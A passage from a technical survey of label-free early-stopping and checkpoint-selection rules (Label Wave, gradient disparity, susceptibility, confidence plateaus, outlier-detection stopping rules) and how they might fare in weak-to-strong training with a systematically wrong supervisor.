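*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes a stopping rule called Label Wave, which needs only the network's own predictions.

1. After each epoch, record the class the network predicts for every training example.
2. Count the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last few epochs.
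4. Save the checkpoint whenever the average reaches a new low.
5. Stop after a fixed number of epochs without a new low, and go back to the saved checkpoint.

The count of prediction changes falls while the network learns patterns that many examples share. When the network starts to fit wrong labels, the weight changes also alter its answers to other examples, so the count rises. In a run on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, the rise began at about the epoch where true accuracy peaked. Afterwards, the network no longer consistently classified more than half of the correctly labelled training images over eight epochs. Much later, the count fell again as the network settled on the labels it had memorized. The rule therefore uses the first minimum, because the lowest count may come after memorization.

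*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) provides related evidence. On CIFAR-10, the share of mislabelled training images to which the network gave the wrong label fell at first and later rose to 100%. The network has to change its answers to those images between the two phases.

Yuan and colleagues tested the rule on seven image datasets and one set of news articles. The percentages below are true accuracies.

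| Data and label errors | Best checkpoint | Label Wave's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% spread evenly | 37.5% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% that depend on the image | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% that depend on the image | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% from human labellers | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Clothing1M, real labelling errors | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| News articles | 42.6% | 42.1% |

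The stopping regret was below one percentage point in every reported setting. In two of them, the selected checkpoint is reported to have beaten the best one, which is impossible within a single run, so tiny differences don't mean much. The comparison also leaves out the last checkpoint, so it's hard to tell how much of the available gain the rule captured.

Label Wave also beat early stopping on a held-out part of the training data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, it reached 81.6% accuracy, against 80.3% for validation with 5% of the data held out and 78.9% with 20% held out. Most of its lead over validation with 20% held out probably came from having more images to train on. In a similar run where Label Wave also trained on only 80% of the images, it reached 79.4%, half a point more than validation with the same split. Not having to hold out data matters less with a weak supervisor,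 which can easily label additional inputs if the trainer has them.

Averaging the count over three epochs strengthened its correlation with true accuracy from −0.86 to −0.96.

Yuan and colleagues say that Label Wave does not work when there is very little label noise, or when strong regularization keeps the network from fitting wrong labels. The count of prediction changes may then have no meaningful minimum. They add that early stopping may not be necessary in such cases. But the rule will still end training after any chance dip followed by enough higher counts, which could leave a student less accurate if its true accuracy was still rising.

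In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) compared stopping rules, including Label Wave, on MNIST with a small network and artificial label noise. Their own candidate rule stops training when the average complexity of the network's predictions peaks, where complexity is zero both for an even spread over all classes and for complete certainty. This rule did about as well as established rules with up to 40% wrong labels, but lost much more accuracy than they did at 60% and above. It also did worse than they did when all the mislabeled examples in a class had the same wrong label.

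### The evidence criterion

A gradient computed from a limited number of examples is only an estimate, so it will not be exactly zero even when a weight already has its best value. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) proposed stopping once the gradients are no larger than chance would produce.

Let g_k be the average gradient for weight k over M examples, let s_k² be its variance between examples, and let D be the number of weights. If the true gradient is zero, g_k² should be about s_k²/M. The rule stops training when:

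1 − (M / D) × sum over all weights of (g_k² / s_k²) > 0

For example, if a gradient has a standard deviation of 1 across 10,000 examples, chance alone produces an average gradient of about 0.01. When the measured gradients are typically smaller than that, further training is probably fitting chance patterns in the dataset.

The first experiments used ordinary labels without added noise. In one, a model learned to classify breast cancer cells from 200 labelled examples. When 60 of them were set aside for validation, the validation loss was misleading because it kept falling while the model overfitted. The evidence criterion stopped training at a reasonable point, although not the best one. Because this run trained on all 200 examples, its test loss was still lower than any reached in the run with validation. On MNIST, where a validation set of 10,000 images was reliable, the criterion stopped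 somewhat too early in a run that used the full dataset at every step. The test loss was 0.12, compared with 0.09 when validation was used.

Mahsereci and colleagues point out that the criterion assumes the model passes through a better solution before it fits the training data. If the model never overfits, the criterion stops training too early. They consider the assumption reasonable for models that start with small weights, but a pretrained student's initial weights already encode a great deal.

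### Gradient disparity

In *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2021) compared the gradients of different batches, the small groups of examples used for single training steps. Suppose one copy of a network takes a step on batch A and another copy on batch B. If the network is learning patterns that the batches share, the first copy should improve on B almost as much as the second does. If it is memorizing, the first copy will improve little on B.

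They derived an upper bound on this loss of benefit. Under simplifying assumptions, including Gaussian noise in the weights, the bound depends on the distance between the two gradients:

gradient disparity = ‖g_A − g_B‖

In practice, they rescaled the losses to make early and late values comparable, then averaged the distance between every pair among five batches. They stopped training once the disparity had increased in five epochs or, in a stricter version, in five consecutive epochs.

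Their comparison included the evidence criterion. The table shows true error on MNIST for a network trained with half the labels replaced by random ones. For five-fold cross-validation, the researchers trained five networks, each with a different fifth of the noisy data held out.

| Stopping method | True error |
|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 13.8% |
| Gradient disparity | 16.7% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 17.9% |
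| Evidence criterion | 24.6% |
| No early stopping | 25.7% |
| Angle between gradients | 35.7% |

Gradient disparity captured about three quarters of the possible gain, and the evidence criterion about a tenth. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels random, the evidence criterion again helped only a little, reducing the error from 76.0% without early stopping to 73.2%. Unlike the evidence criterion, gradient disparity and the variance of the gradients reliably reflected how noisy the labels were, and both gave the same stopping points.

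The advantage over cross-validation was not always large. On the full MNIST training set, again with half of the labels random, both methods ended at 97.3% accuracy.

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, or with one of its variants. Forouzesh and Thiran warn that disparity alone may be insufficient with Adam. In one of their Adam runs, disparity started to fall after about 20 epochs while test loss kept rising, although the earlier increase in disparity had still marked a good stopping point. Storing gradients could also be a problem, since one gradient for a student with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and five take up 80 gigabytes.

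### Susceptibility to random labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) tests for memorization more directly, by giving the network randomly labelled images, which it can only memorize.

The researchers began with single pictures. They used one network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels, which had 95% accuracy, and another trained with 50% label noise, which had 58%. They then trained both to label one picture of a deer as a cat. The more accurate network took 99 steps to learn the wrong label, while the other took two.

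Repeating such a test throughout training would be slow, so the practical version takes one step at a time:

1. Take a batch of inputs and give them random labels.
2. Measure the network's loss on this batch.
3. Make a copy of the network, train the copy for one step on the batch and measure the loss again.
4. Record how far the loss dropped, discard the copy and continue normal training.

Susceptibility is the average of these drops since the start of training. Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels that a network had memorized.

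A network that always gives the same answer may have low susceptibility, so Forouzesh and colleagues looked for models that combined below-average susceptibility with above-average accuracy on the noisy training labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, the selected models averaged 76.2% true accuracy. Selecting models by their actual fit on right and wrong labels, which requires the true labels, gave 77.9%. Models with high training accuracy and high susceptibility averaged 70.6%.

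The method also worked when the label errors were less random. On Clothing1M, the selected models averaged 61.8% accuracy, against 57.9% for models with high training accuracy and high susceptibility. On CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, the selected models averaged 87.2%, against 85.4%. These results are encouraging for weak supervision, because a weak supervisor's mistakes also depend on the input. But most of the comparisons are between networks with different designs and training settings, which can differ much more than successive checkpoints of a single student.

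For a single run, the researchers suggest taking a checkpoint from before susceptibility rises sharply, or the last checkpoint if it never does. They do not say how sharp the rise must be. Susceptibility is also averaged over the whole run, which delays the warning. If the loss drops by 0.1 at each of the first 1,000 tests and by 0.2 at each of the next 100, the average rises only from 0.1 to 0.109. An average over recent tests might work better, although that is not the rule used in these experiments.

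Memorization is not always harmful, as the earlier cat and dog experiments showed. Forouzesh and colleagues found networks that had memorized every wrong label and still had high true accuracy. Some networks that fitted the correct labels equally well but memorized fewer wrong ones were no more accurate.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied how a network arranges its training examples as points in the high-dimensional space of its second-to-last layer's outputs.

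Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If halving the distance from a point leaves a quarter of its neighbours, the local dimension is 2. If it leaves about a thousandth, the dimension is 10. For an example with k nearest neighbours at distances r_1 to r_k, the largest of which is r_max, the estimate is:

dimension = −1 / (average of ln(r_i / r_max))

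Ma and colleagues measured this dimension with 20 neighbours in random batches of 128 examples, then averaged the results. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST with correct labels, the dimension fell during training and then levelled off. With 40% random label errors, the dimension fell and later rose, while true accuracy rose and later fell. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes the same pattern.

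A possible explanation is that learning a wrong label moves an example away from similar ones and into the region of another class. If a network learns to label a particular deer as a cat, that deer becomes an outlier among the cats, and the space around it needs extra dimensions to fit it in.

Ma and colleagues placed the turning point where the dimension was more than two standard deviations above its average over a window of earlier epochs. They then returned to the previous epoch and continued training on a mixture of the given labels and the network's own predictions, giving the predictions more weight as the dimension rose. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label errors, the method reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. This result supports the combined method but does not show how accurate the network was at the turning point. They left as an open question how the dimension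 behaves when errors favour particular wrong classes.

### The noise-rate rule

A trainer who knows what share of the labels is wrong can use a simpler rule. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) suggests stopping when the training error falls to that share. If 30% of the labels are wrong, training stops once the network's predictions match 70% of all the labels.

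The rule would be perfect if a network learned every correct label before any wrong one. The theorem for abundant data in *From Linear to Nonlinear* describes such a case.

Song and colleagues define the ideal stopping point as the point where precision equals recall. Precision is the share of memorized examples whose labels are correct, and recall is the share of correctly labelled examples that the network has memorized. Both have the same numerator, so they are equal exactly when the number of memorized examples equals the number of correct labels. The noise-rate rule therefore stops at roughly the intended point even if the network has memorized some wrong labels by then. But precision and recall are then below 100%, and another checkpoint may be more accurate.

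In Song and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule did worse overall than using 1,000 correctly labelled images to decide when to stop. They expected it to improve if training stopped slightly earlier. Networks memorized wrong labels sooner when all the mislabelled examples of a class had the same wrong label than when the wrong labels were spread evenly across classes. In both versions, training continued after the stopping point on examples whose labels the network had already learned, so the published scores are for the network after this further training.

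*FedEFC* (2025) adapts the idea to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data. It uses the devices' noisy training labels in place of the correctly labelled images and ends the initial phase when the model's average accuracy on those labels drops. This rule would not trigger for a student that keeps getting better at predicting its supervisor's labels.

For a weak supervisor with accuracy a, the noise-rate rule would stop when the student agrees with a share a of the weak labels. On a yes-or-no task, the student's true accuracy on the same examples is then:

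true accuracy = 1 − 2a × (1 − c)

Here c is again the student's accuracy on questions the supervisor gets right. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions. If c is 100% at the stopping point, the student is always right. If c is 90%, the student's true accuracy is 86%, and if c is 80%, it is only 72%. If c is below about 79%, the student is less accurate than its supervisor. The trainer cannot measure c without knowing which weak labels are correct.

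The rule also needs an estimate of a, and the most dependable way to get one is to compare the supervisor's labels with some true labels. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the typical sampling error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 true labels and 1.4 with 1,000. But a trainer who has true labels for the actual task could use them as an ordinary validation set instead. If true labels exist only for easier questions, the supervisor probably does better on those, so the estimate of a would be too high and training would stop too late. Without true labels, the trainer would have to rely on the supervisor's average confidence.

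### When the supervisor's error is a pattern

These signals may not react when a student learns systematic errors. If a supervisor mislabels long questions, batches with long questions push the student in similar directions, so their gradients may not diverge. The student's representations of long questions can also shift together, so none becomes an outlier. A student that has learned these errors may not memorize random labels any faster.

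Prediction changes may be just as uninformative. In the earlier example with a 70% accurate supervisor, the student's true accuracy falls from 81% to 75.5%, which requires it to change its answers to at least 12.5% of the questions. If this happens gradually over 50 checks, an extra 0.25% of answers change between one check and the next. Suppose ordinary fluctuation already changes 2%. On a set of 1,000 questions, the number of changed answers rises from 20 to 22.5, but chance alone typically moves it by 4 or 5.

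The table compares several stopping rules on the same training run, using the two-component example from the section on learning speeds. In that example, the student learns the truth quickly and the supervisor's error slowly, and the best stopping time is about 5. The table assumes Gaussian inputs, and the evidence criterion uses 1,000 examples.

| Signal | What happens after t = 5 | Consequence |
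|---|---|---|
| Size of prediction changes | Keeps falling | No minimum at which to stop |
| Distance between batch gradients, without rescaling | Keeps falling | No increase at which to stop |
| Evidence criterion's average ratio, M × g² / s² | Stays near 250 | Never drops below 1, so training continues |
| Drop in loss on randomly labelled data | Rises by less than 2% | No sharp rise |
| Weak-label loss compared with the supervisor's true loss | Has already fallen below it | The noise-rate rule stops at t = 2.7 |

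The evidence criterion separates gradients caused by limited data from those that would persist with unlimited data. It fails because gradients from the supervisor's systematic error would persist, and the criterion counts them as worth learning.

The size of prediction changes differs slightly from Label Wave's count of changed answers. A small change can reverse an answer near the decision boundary, while a large one may leave the answer as it was. The count could therefore still rise in a real student, but a systematic error does not guarantee that it will.

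The noise-rate rule does well in this example because it uses information about the supervisor that the other signals don't include. Its true loss is 0.0048, about 1/19 of the supervisor's 0.09. The rule also tolerates a bad estimate of the supervisor's loss. Training stops at about t = 20 with a true loss of 0.003 if the estimate is 0.06, and at t = 1.7 with a true loss of 0.033 if it is 0.12.

But the rule still depends on the student learning the truth before the error. If the truth is in the slow component and the error in the fast one, the rule stops at about t = 120. By then the student has copied the entire error and still lacks part of the truth, and its loss is twice the supervisor's.

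Label Wave and susceptibility worked well with human labelling errors, which are partly predictable, like a weak supervisor's. This is the best reason to expect more from these signals than the example suggests. However, the networks in those tests trained for many epochs, so they could also memorize the errors they had not learned as patterns, and the signals may have detected this memorization. A student that sees each example once or twice has much less opportunity to memorize errors.

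Baygorrea and Gomes offer an experimental way to tell the two processes apart. They measure memorization as the information that a network's predictions contain about the noisy labels, beyond what the true class implies. On MNIST, this measure rose during training for the training images but stayed near zero for new images whose labels had newly drawn random errors. They note that the measure can also reflect learnable patterns when label errors depend on the input.

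Their measure requires true classes, but a trainer can make a cruder comparison without them. If the student agrees with the weak labels much more often on examples it has trained on than on new ones, it is probably memorizing, and memorization signals might help decide when to stop. If agreement rises equally on both, the student is learning something general, which may be the task or the supervisor's systematic errors. In that case, a lack of memorization warnings is weak evidence that true accuracy is still rising.

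### From epochs to training steps

Most of these rules measure once per epoch. As with patience, a short fine-tuning run needs more frequent checks, perhaps every few dozen or hundred steps.

Measuring prediction changes works best on a fixed set of inputs that the student does not train on. At each check, the student answers the same questions, and the trainer counts how many answers differ from those at the previous check. Keeping the set fixed ensures that each answer has a previous one to compare with. The inputs need no labels, not even from the weak supervisor, because the count uses only the student's answers.

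Counting prediction changes on a fixed set outside the training data may also miss memorization, because the student may memorize a training example without changing its answers to other questions. Label Wave was tested by counting changes on the training examples, so its results don't show how clear the minimum would be on unseen inputs. Tracking some training examples as well would be closer to the original method, but the student has not yet seen many of them during the first epoch.

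The set has to be fairly large. Suppose the share of changed answers rises from 2% to 2.5% after the minimum. With 1,000 questions, the count rises by 5, from 20 to 25, but two such counts typically differ by about 7 by chance. With 10,000 questions, it rises by 50, from 200 to 250, and the typical chance difference is about 21. Averaging over several checks would further reduce the noise but delay noticing the rise.

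If the time between checks is very short, few answers change and the counts are mostly noise. If it is long, an answer that changes and then changes back is counted as unchanged, and the student may copy many errors before the next check.

Fine-tuning runs also tend to vary the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A common schedule raises it briefly at first, then lowers it for the rest of the run. The initial increase can make prediction changes rise, creating an early minimum unrelated to wrong labels. The long decrease makes them fall, which can hide a real increase. Label Wave's basic experiments used a constant learning rate, and a trainer who wants to copy the rule could do the same. The trainer could also divide the number of changed predictions by the learning rate, but that number may not be proportional to step size.

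Susceptibility is easier to convert because it already works in single steps. Its test step should stay the same size when the learning rate changes, or the measured drop in loss will shrink along with the learning rate. The noise-rate rule needs a different adjustment. During the first epoch, agreement on examples the student has yet to train on is the same as agreement on held-out weak labels. If the supervisor's errors are random flips, this agreement can exceed the supervisor's accuracy only by luck, so the rule would rarely stop training before the student was almost perfect. If the errors are systematic, agreement can exceed the supervisor's accuracy, but only after the student has started to copy them. With a 70% accurate supervisor and a student that is right on 90% of the questions the supervisor gets right, the rule stops training when the student has copied 23% of the supervisor's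 errors.

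## Stopping on the student's confidence and consistency

The student gives a probability for each answer, which the trainer can use as a measure of confidence. The trainer can also measure consistency by checking whether an answer stays the same when the question is asked in a different form. Neither measurement requires labels, so the trainer could stop when confidence levels off or when consistency starts to fall.

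No published experiment seems to have compared a confidence-plateau rule with oracle stopping in weak-to-strong training. The evidence comes from theory and from related problems such as outlier detection and reinforcement learning.

### What the trainer can measure

| Signal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean confidence | Average probability that the student gives to its own answer |
| Mean entropy | Average of −Σ p ln p over the possible answers, which is zero for complete certainty |
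| Confident disagreement | Share of inputs on which the student gives at least 90% to an answer the supervisor rejects |
| Agreement across rewordings | Chance that two random wordings of a question get the same answer |
| Swap-consistency | 1 − \|p − (1 − p′)\|, where p and p′ are the probabilities given to the first-listed reply before and after swapping two replies |

Confidence and entropy carry much the same information. On a yes-or-no question, a confidence of 90% always gives an entropy of 0.33, and a confidence of 50% gives 0.69.

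### A confidence-plateau rule

1. Set aside unlabelled questions that the student does not train on.
2. At regular checks, measure the student's mean confidence on them.
3. Average the last w checks, and separately the w checks before those.
4. Call the check flat if the newer average is less than δ above the older one.
5. Stop after k flat checks in a row, and keep the checkpoint from the first of them.

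A trainer might start with w = 5, δ = half a percentage point and k = 3. The rule also needs a minimum training time, because confidence can be flat before the student has learned anything.

Ideally, the student's confidence rises quickly while it learns patterns that most weak labels support, then levels off when only the supervisor's mistakes are left to learn.

### What a plateau can mean

Suppose the student trains on hard labels and sees each example once. Cross-entropy is lowest when the probability the student gives each answer matches how often the weak labels give that answer on similar examples. If 30% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, the student's confidence should therefore level off at 70% once it has fully learned the task.

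If the 30% are systematic errors, a student that has learned the task but not the errors still does best at 70% confidence, but its confidence climbs towards 100% as it learns to predict the errors. If it learns the errors much later than the task, confidence plateaus between the two rises, and the rule stops training in the right place. If the two kinds of learning overlap, confidence may not level off until the student has copied most of the errors.

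For a student whose probabilities match the weak labels in this way, mean confidence equals weak-label agreement on new inputs. In the earlier example, agreement rises from 75% to 87.5% while true accuracy falls from 81% to 75.5%, and confidence would rise with agreement. A plateau rule would then fail for the same reason as stopping on held-out weak labels.

The student's confidence adds information only when it differs from the student's rate of agreement with the weak labels. Answers the student gives with at least 90% confidence should conflict with the hard weak labels at most 10% of the time. If they conflict much more often, the student may be relying on what it learned in pretraining, or it may be overconfident.

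Whether disagreement is good depends on who is right. On a yes-or-no task:

student accuracy = supervisor accuracy + disagreement × (2 × share of disagreements where the student is right − 1)

In the example, disagreement falls from 25% to 12.5% of inputs, and the student is right in 72% of the disagreements at both checkpoints, so its accuracy drops by 5.5 points. If the student were right in only 25% of them, the same fall in disagreement would raise accuracy by 6.25 points. A rule that stops training when confident disagreement starts to fall therefore relies on the student being right in most of these disagreements. That is plausible for a strong student, but the trainer can't verify it without true labels.

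Soft labels pull the student's confidence towards the supervisor's, so a student that starts out more confident may become less confident as it trains. By the time its confidence settles at the supervisor's level, it may have copied the supervisor completely.

*Teacher-Student Learning Paradigm for Tri-training* (2019) describes an earlier method in which models label data for one another. It treats a similar point as the natural end of training, when the student's confidence threshold reaches its teachers'. It calls this the graduation point and assumes that the student has nothing more to learn from them. With a weak supervisor, the student may have stopped learning anything useful long before that.

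A confidence loss raises confidence by construction. At the full weight that Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the training target for the student's preferred answer is at least 75%, even if the supervisor gives that answer zero probability. They phased the weight in gradually, so confidence could also rise during that period and level off when it ended, whether or not the student had finished learning.

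High confidence doesn't protect against copied errors either. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that confidently wrong weak labels can destabilize a student's learning when the inputs differ from those it trained on.

### Agreement across rewordings

If n_c of V wordings of a question lead to answer c, the agreement on that question is:

agreement = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (V(V − 1))

With ten wordings, of which eight lead to "yes" and two to "no", the agreement is 58/90, or 64%.

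A model that answers "yes" to everything has perfect agreement, even when its answers are wrong. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains models to be less sensitive to wording, therefore reports task performance alongside agreement. Measuring task performance requires true labels, so a label-free stopping rule can't use this check.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, instead chose checkpoints with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

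κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the average agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each wording drew answers at random from the model's overall mix of answers. Suppose one checkpoint answers "yes" half the time and has 80% agreement, while another answers "yes" 95% of the time and has 92% agreement. Their kappas are 0.60 and 0.16, so the first checkpoint scores higher on kappa and the second on raw agreement. The correction can also mislead, because the second checkpoint may be the better one if 95% of the true answers are "yes".

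Zhou and colleagues trained T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to give the same answer to different wordings of unlabelled questions, without a weak supervisor. On some datasets the model improved at first, then began giving the same answer to every question. They therefore tracked kappa, a measure of agreement between answers that corrects for chance, and kept the checkpoint after which it only fell.

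On most of 11 datasets, this checkpoint was close to the one with the best true accuracy. On WSC, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the selected checkpoint had an accuracy of 58.3%, compared with 69.2% before training. Another checkpoint from the same run did better than the untrained model.

WSC also shows that a model can become more consistent but less accurate. Kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46 while accuracy fell by 11 points. On ANLI R1, a set of difficult inference questions, kappa fell from 0.22 to 0.15 while accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.4%. In all, kappa and accuracy moved in opposite directions on five of the 11 datasets between the untrained model and the chosen checkpoint.

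A trainer can also compare the answers of different checkpoints. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a rule that scores checkpoints by their agreement with the most common answers across the run, using only the inputs. With a weak supervisor, the result could depend on when the student starts copying the supervisor's errors. If most saved checkpoints come from after that point, the most common answers will contain those errors, and the rule will favour a late checkpoint.

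### Swapped answer order as a training objective

When a model compares two replies, its preference should not depend on which one comes first. One of the methods that AI agents devised in the study by Wen and colleagues used this as a training objective. It scores the student by:

average of (swap-consistency × |2p − 1|)

The second factor is 0 when the student is undecided and 1 when it is certain. A student that gives reply A a 90% probability in both orders scores 0.8. A student that gives 90% to whichever reply comes first scores 0.16, because its swap-consistency is 0.2.

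The full method has several parts:

1. A probe searches the student's internal features for a direction that separates better from worse replies, without using labels. The weak labels then settle which end of this direction means "better".
2. The method resamples the training data to favour examples where the probe and the supervisor agree.
3. The student trains for one pass on the supervisor's soft labels for these examples.
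4. An evolution strategy tries small random changes to the student's adjustable weights, and moves the weights towards changes that raise the score. Each trial uses 200 unlabelled training examples.
5. The method repeats all this with 16 random seeds and combines the resulting students, using both reply orders and leaving out extreme predictions.

This combination reached a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for the best of the existing methods that two of the researchers had tuned by hand.

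The result does not show how much the consistency score helped, or whether it would work as a stopping rule. The probe, the resampling and the 16-student ensemble may each account for much of the gain, and the method used the score to change the student's weights, not to choose among checkpoints. The agents could also check the PGR as often as they liked. A direct test would train an ordinary student, pick the checkpoint with the highest consistency score and compare it with the oracle's choice.

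Such a rule would also miss a bias that the student applies consistently. A student that confidently prefers the longer reply gives the same preference in both orders, so it gets a high score. If the supervisor has this bias, the score may rise as the student copies it.

Another of the agents' methods corrected weak labels by treating stable preferences across prompts and reply orders as a sign of reliability. It reached a PGR of 0.78. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved results by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the model's initial preferences being too weak to correct the labels.

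### When models train on their own confidence

Reinforcement learning is a harsher test of these signals. A model generates answers and becomes more likely to produce ones like those that were rewarded. Some methods need no true answers because they reward the model's certainty, or agreement with its most common answer.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried both rewards on 1,024 training questions. Rewarding certainty eventually made performance collapse in every setting. Rewarding the majority answer helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining. On science questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

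*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found a similar rise and fall with majority answers. The accuracy of the majority answers kept declining before performance dropped sharply, and leaving out the wrong ones stabilized training. According to the theory summarized in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), this kind of training pushes the model towards its initial majority answer on each problem, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong.

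These models were trained directly to increase the signal, so they had more opportunity to exploit it than a student whose trainer only monitors it. But the results show that confidence and agreement can keep rising while true accuracy falls. A plateau near complete certainty may mean the model has collapsed.

### When the reward levels off

When the reward is external, the trainer can also watch for it to plateau. Rahman and colleagues define the saturation step as the first step where the training reward reaches 99% of its maximum over the run. They trained models on eight questions with correct answers and measured test accuracy before and after this step.

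| Model and test | Saturation step | Gain by then (points) | Largest further gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, science | 61 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Quantum Lock puzzles | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Quantum Lock puzzles | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

The Qwen models made almost all of their improvement on maths before saturation. On the puzzles, stopping at saturation would have given up a large part of the possible gain.

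The saturation step can only be identified after a run ends, because it depends on the run's maximum reward. A rule for stopping during training would have to use a window and threshold, like the confidence-plateau rule above.

The reward curve can also hide bad labels. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. For Llama on maths, the training reward rose in nearly the same way whatever the share of wrong answers, but test performance got worse once half or more were wrong. They advise trainers to treat flat reward and flat test performance together as a sign that more reinforcement learning is unlikely to help, but measuring test performance requires true labels.

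### Rewards on the most uncertain questions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, combine confidence with reward. Their rule scores each checkpoint as follows:

1. Take the questions from the most recent training steps, for example the last 100.
2. Rank them by uncertainty, measured as the average negative log-probability per token of the model's answers.
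3. Keep the most uncertain few percent.
4. Average the rewards for the answers to those questions.

The trainer then chooses the checkpoint with the highest score. The rule needs no validation set, but computing the rewards requires knowing which training answers are correct, and that information isn't available in the weak-to-strong setting.

The researchers tested the method on three models with at most about 1 billion parameters, using three sets of maths problems for training and four benchmarks for evaluation. By their count, it was best or tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons, while the last checkpoint was in 7. With Qwen3-0.6B trained on competition problems, it reached 78.4% on MATH-500, compared with 75.1% for the last checkpoint. With Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on school maths problems, it did slightly worse than the last checkpoint, at 20.3% against 21.0%.

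The percentage of questions to keep was chosen by accuracy on MATH-500, which was also one of the four benchmarks, so those results partly reflect tuning on the test set. The paper also doesn't report the best checkpoint's accuracy, so the stopping regret is unknown.

A trainer with only a weak supervisor could instead reward agreement with the weak labels. But the questions that make the student uncertain may well be ones the supervisor often gets wrong, and the rule would then favour checkpoints that copy those errors.

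### Label-free stopping in outlier detection

The best-tested related methods that use no labels come from outlier detection, the search for unusual items in a dataset. Many of these methods use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs. It usually learns the common items first and reconstructs outliers poorly, so a high loss marks an item as unusual. With more training, it can learn to reconstruct the outliers too, which makes them harder to detect.

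Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EntropyStop*, monitor how the loss is spread over the items. If u_i is item i's share of the total loss, the loss entropy is:

H = −Σ u_i ln u_i

This entropy is low when a few items account for most of the loss, which should happen when the network has learned the common items but not the outliers. The rule keeps the iteration with the lowest entropy and stops training after a fixed number of iterations without a new low.

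To avoid reacting to noise, the method accepts a new low only if the net fall since the previous low is a large enough fraction of the total up-and-down movement between them. The recommended threshold is between 1% and 10%. A confidence-plateau rule could use the same test to distinguish a steady rise from random fluctuation.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on 47 datasets. The table shows average precision, which is higher when the true outliers are near the top of the ranking.

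| Detector | Last iteration | Rule's choice | Best iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.420 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.308 | 0.331 | 0.402 |
| NeuTraL | 0.242 | 0.251 | 0.304 |
| RDP | 0.350 | 0.343 | 0.412 |

The rule achieved about half of the possible gain for the autoencoder and a quarter for DeepSVDD, but for RDP it did slightly worse than using the last iteration. With autoencoders, entropy correlated strongly and negatively with detection performance on more than half of the datasets. On the others, the correlation was weak or positive, often because the items the network scored as unusual were not the ones labelled as outliers.

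The rule depends on outliers being rare, and a weak supervisor's errors usually aren't. Suppose a supervisor is 70% accurate. The student starts out right on every question and then gradually copies the supervisor's errors, always with 90% confidence. The entropy of the student's losses on the weak labels is lowest when it still disagrees with about 11% of them. By then it has copied almost two thirds of the errors, and its true accuracy has dropped to 81%.

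*GradStop* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients instead. After each epoch, it selects the items with the largest gradients, which are probably outliers, and those with the smallest, which are probably normal. For each group it measures cohesion, the length of the summed gradients divided by the sum of their individual lengths. Cohesion is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel out.

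Gradients from normal items should be more similar to each other than gradients from outliers are. GradStop ends training when the normal group's gradients are only slightly more similar to each other than the outlier group's, and that gap has stopped growing. It also measures the angle between the two groups' summed gradients at the start, and keeps the untrained network if the angle is large. A similar option to skip training would be useful in weak-to-strong training, where the student is sometimes most accurate before it sees any weak labels.

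On the same 47 datasets, GradStop raised the average ROC AUC of autoencoders from 0.758 to 0.775, compared with 0.769 for loss entropy. For DeepSVDD, whose performance often declines from the start, GradStop raised the average from 0.502 to 0.648, while loss entropy reached only 0.51. The gains were tiny for two detectors with stronger built-in constraints. RDP rose from 0.742 to 0.747, and a variational autoencoder rose from 0.746 to 0.747. Zhang and colleagues explain that these constraints already prevent most of the decline, leaving little for early stopping to improve.

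A supervisor's systematic errors could make GradStop fail, just as they could with gradient disparity, because wrong labels that follow a pattern can have as much cohesion as correct ones.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

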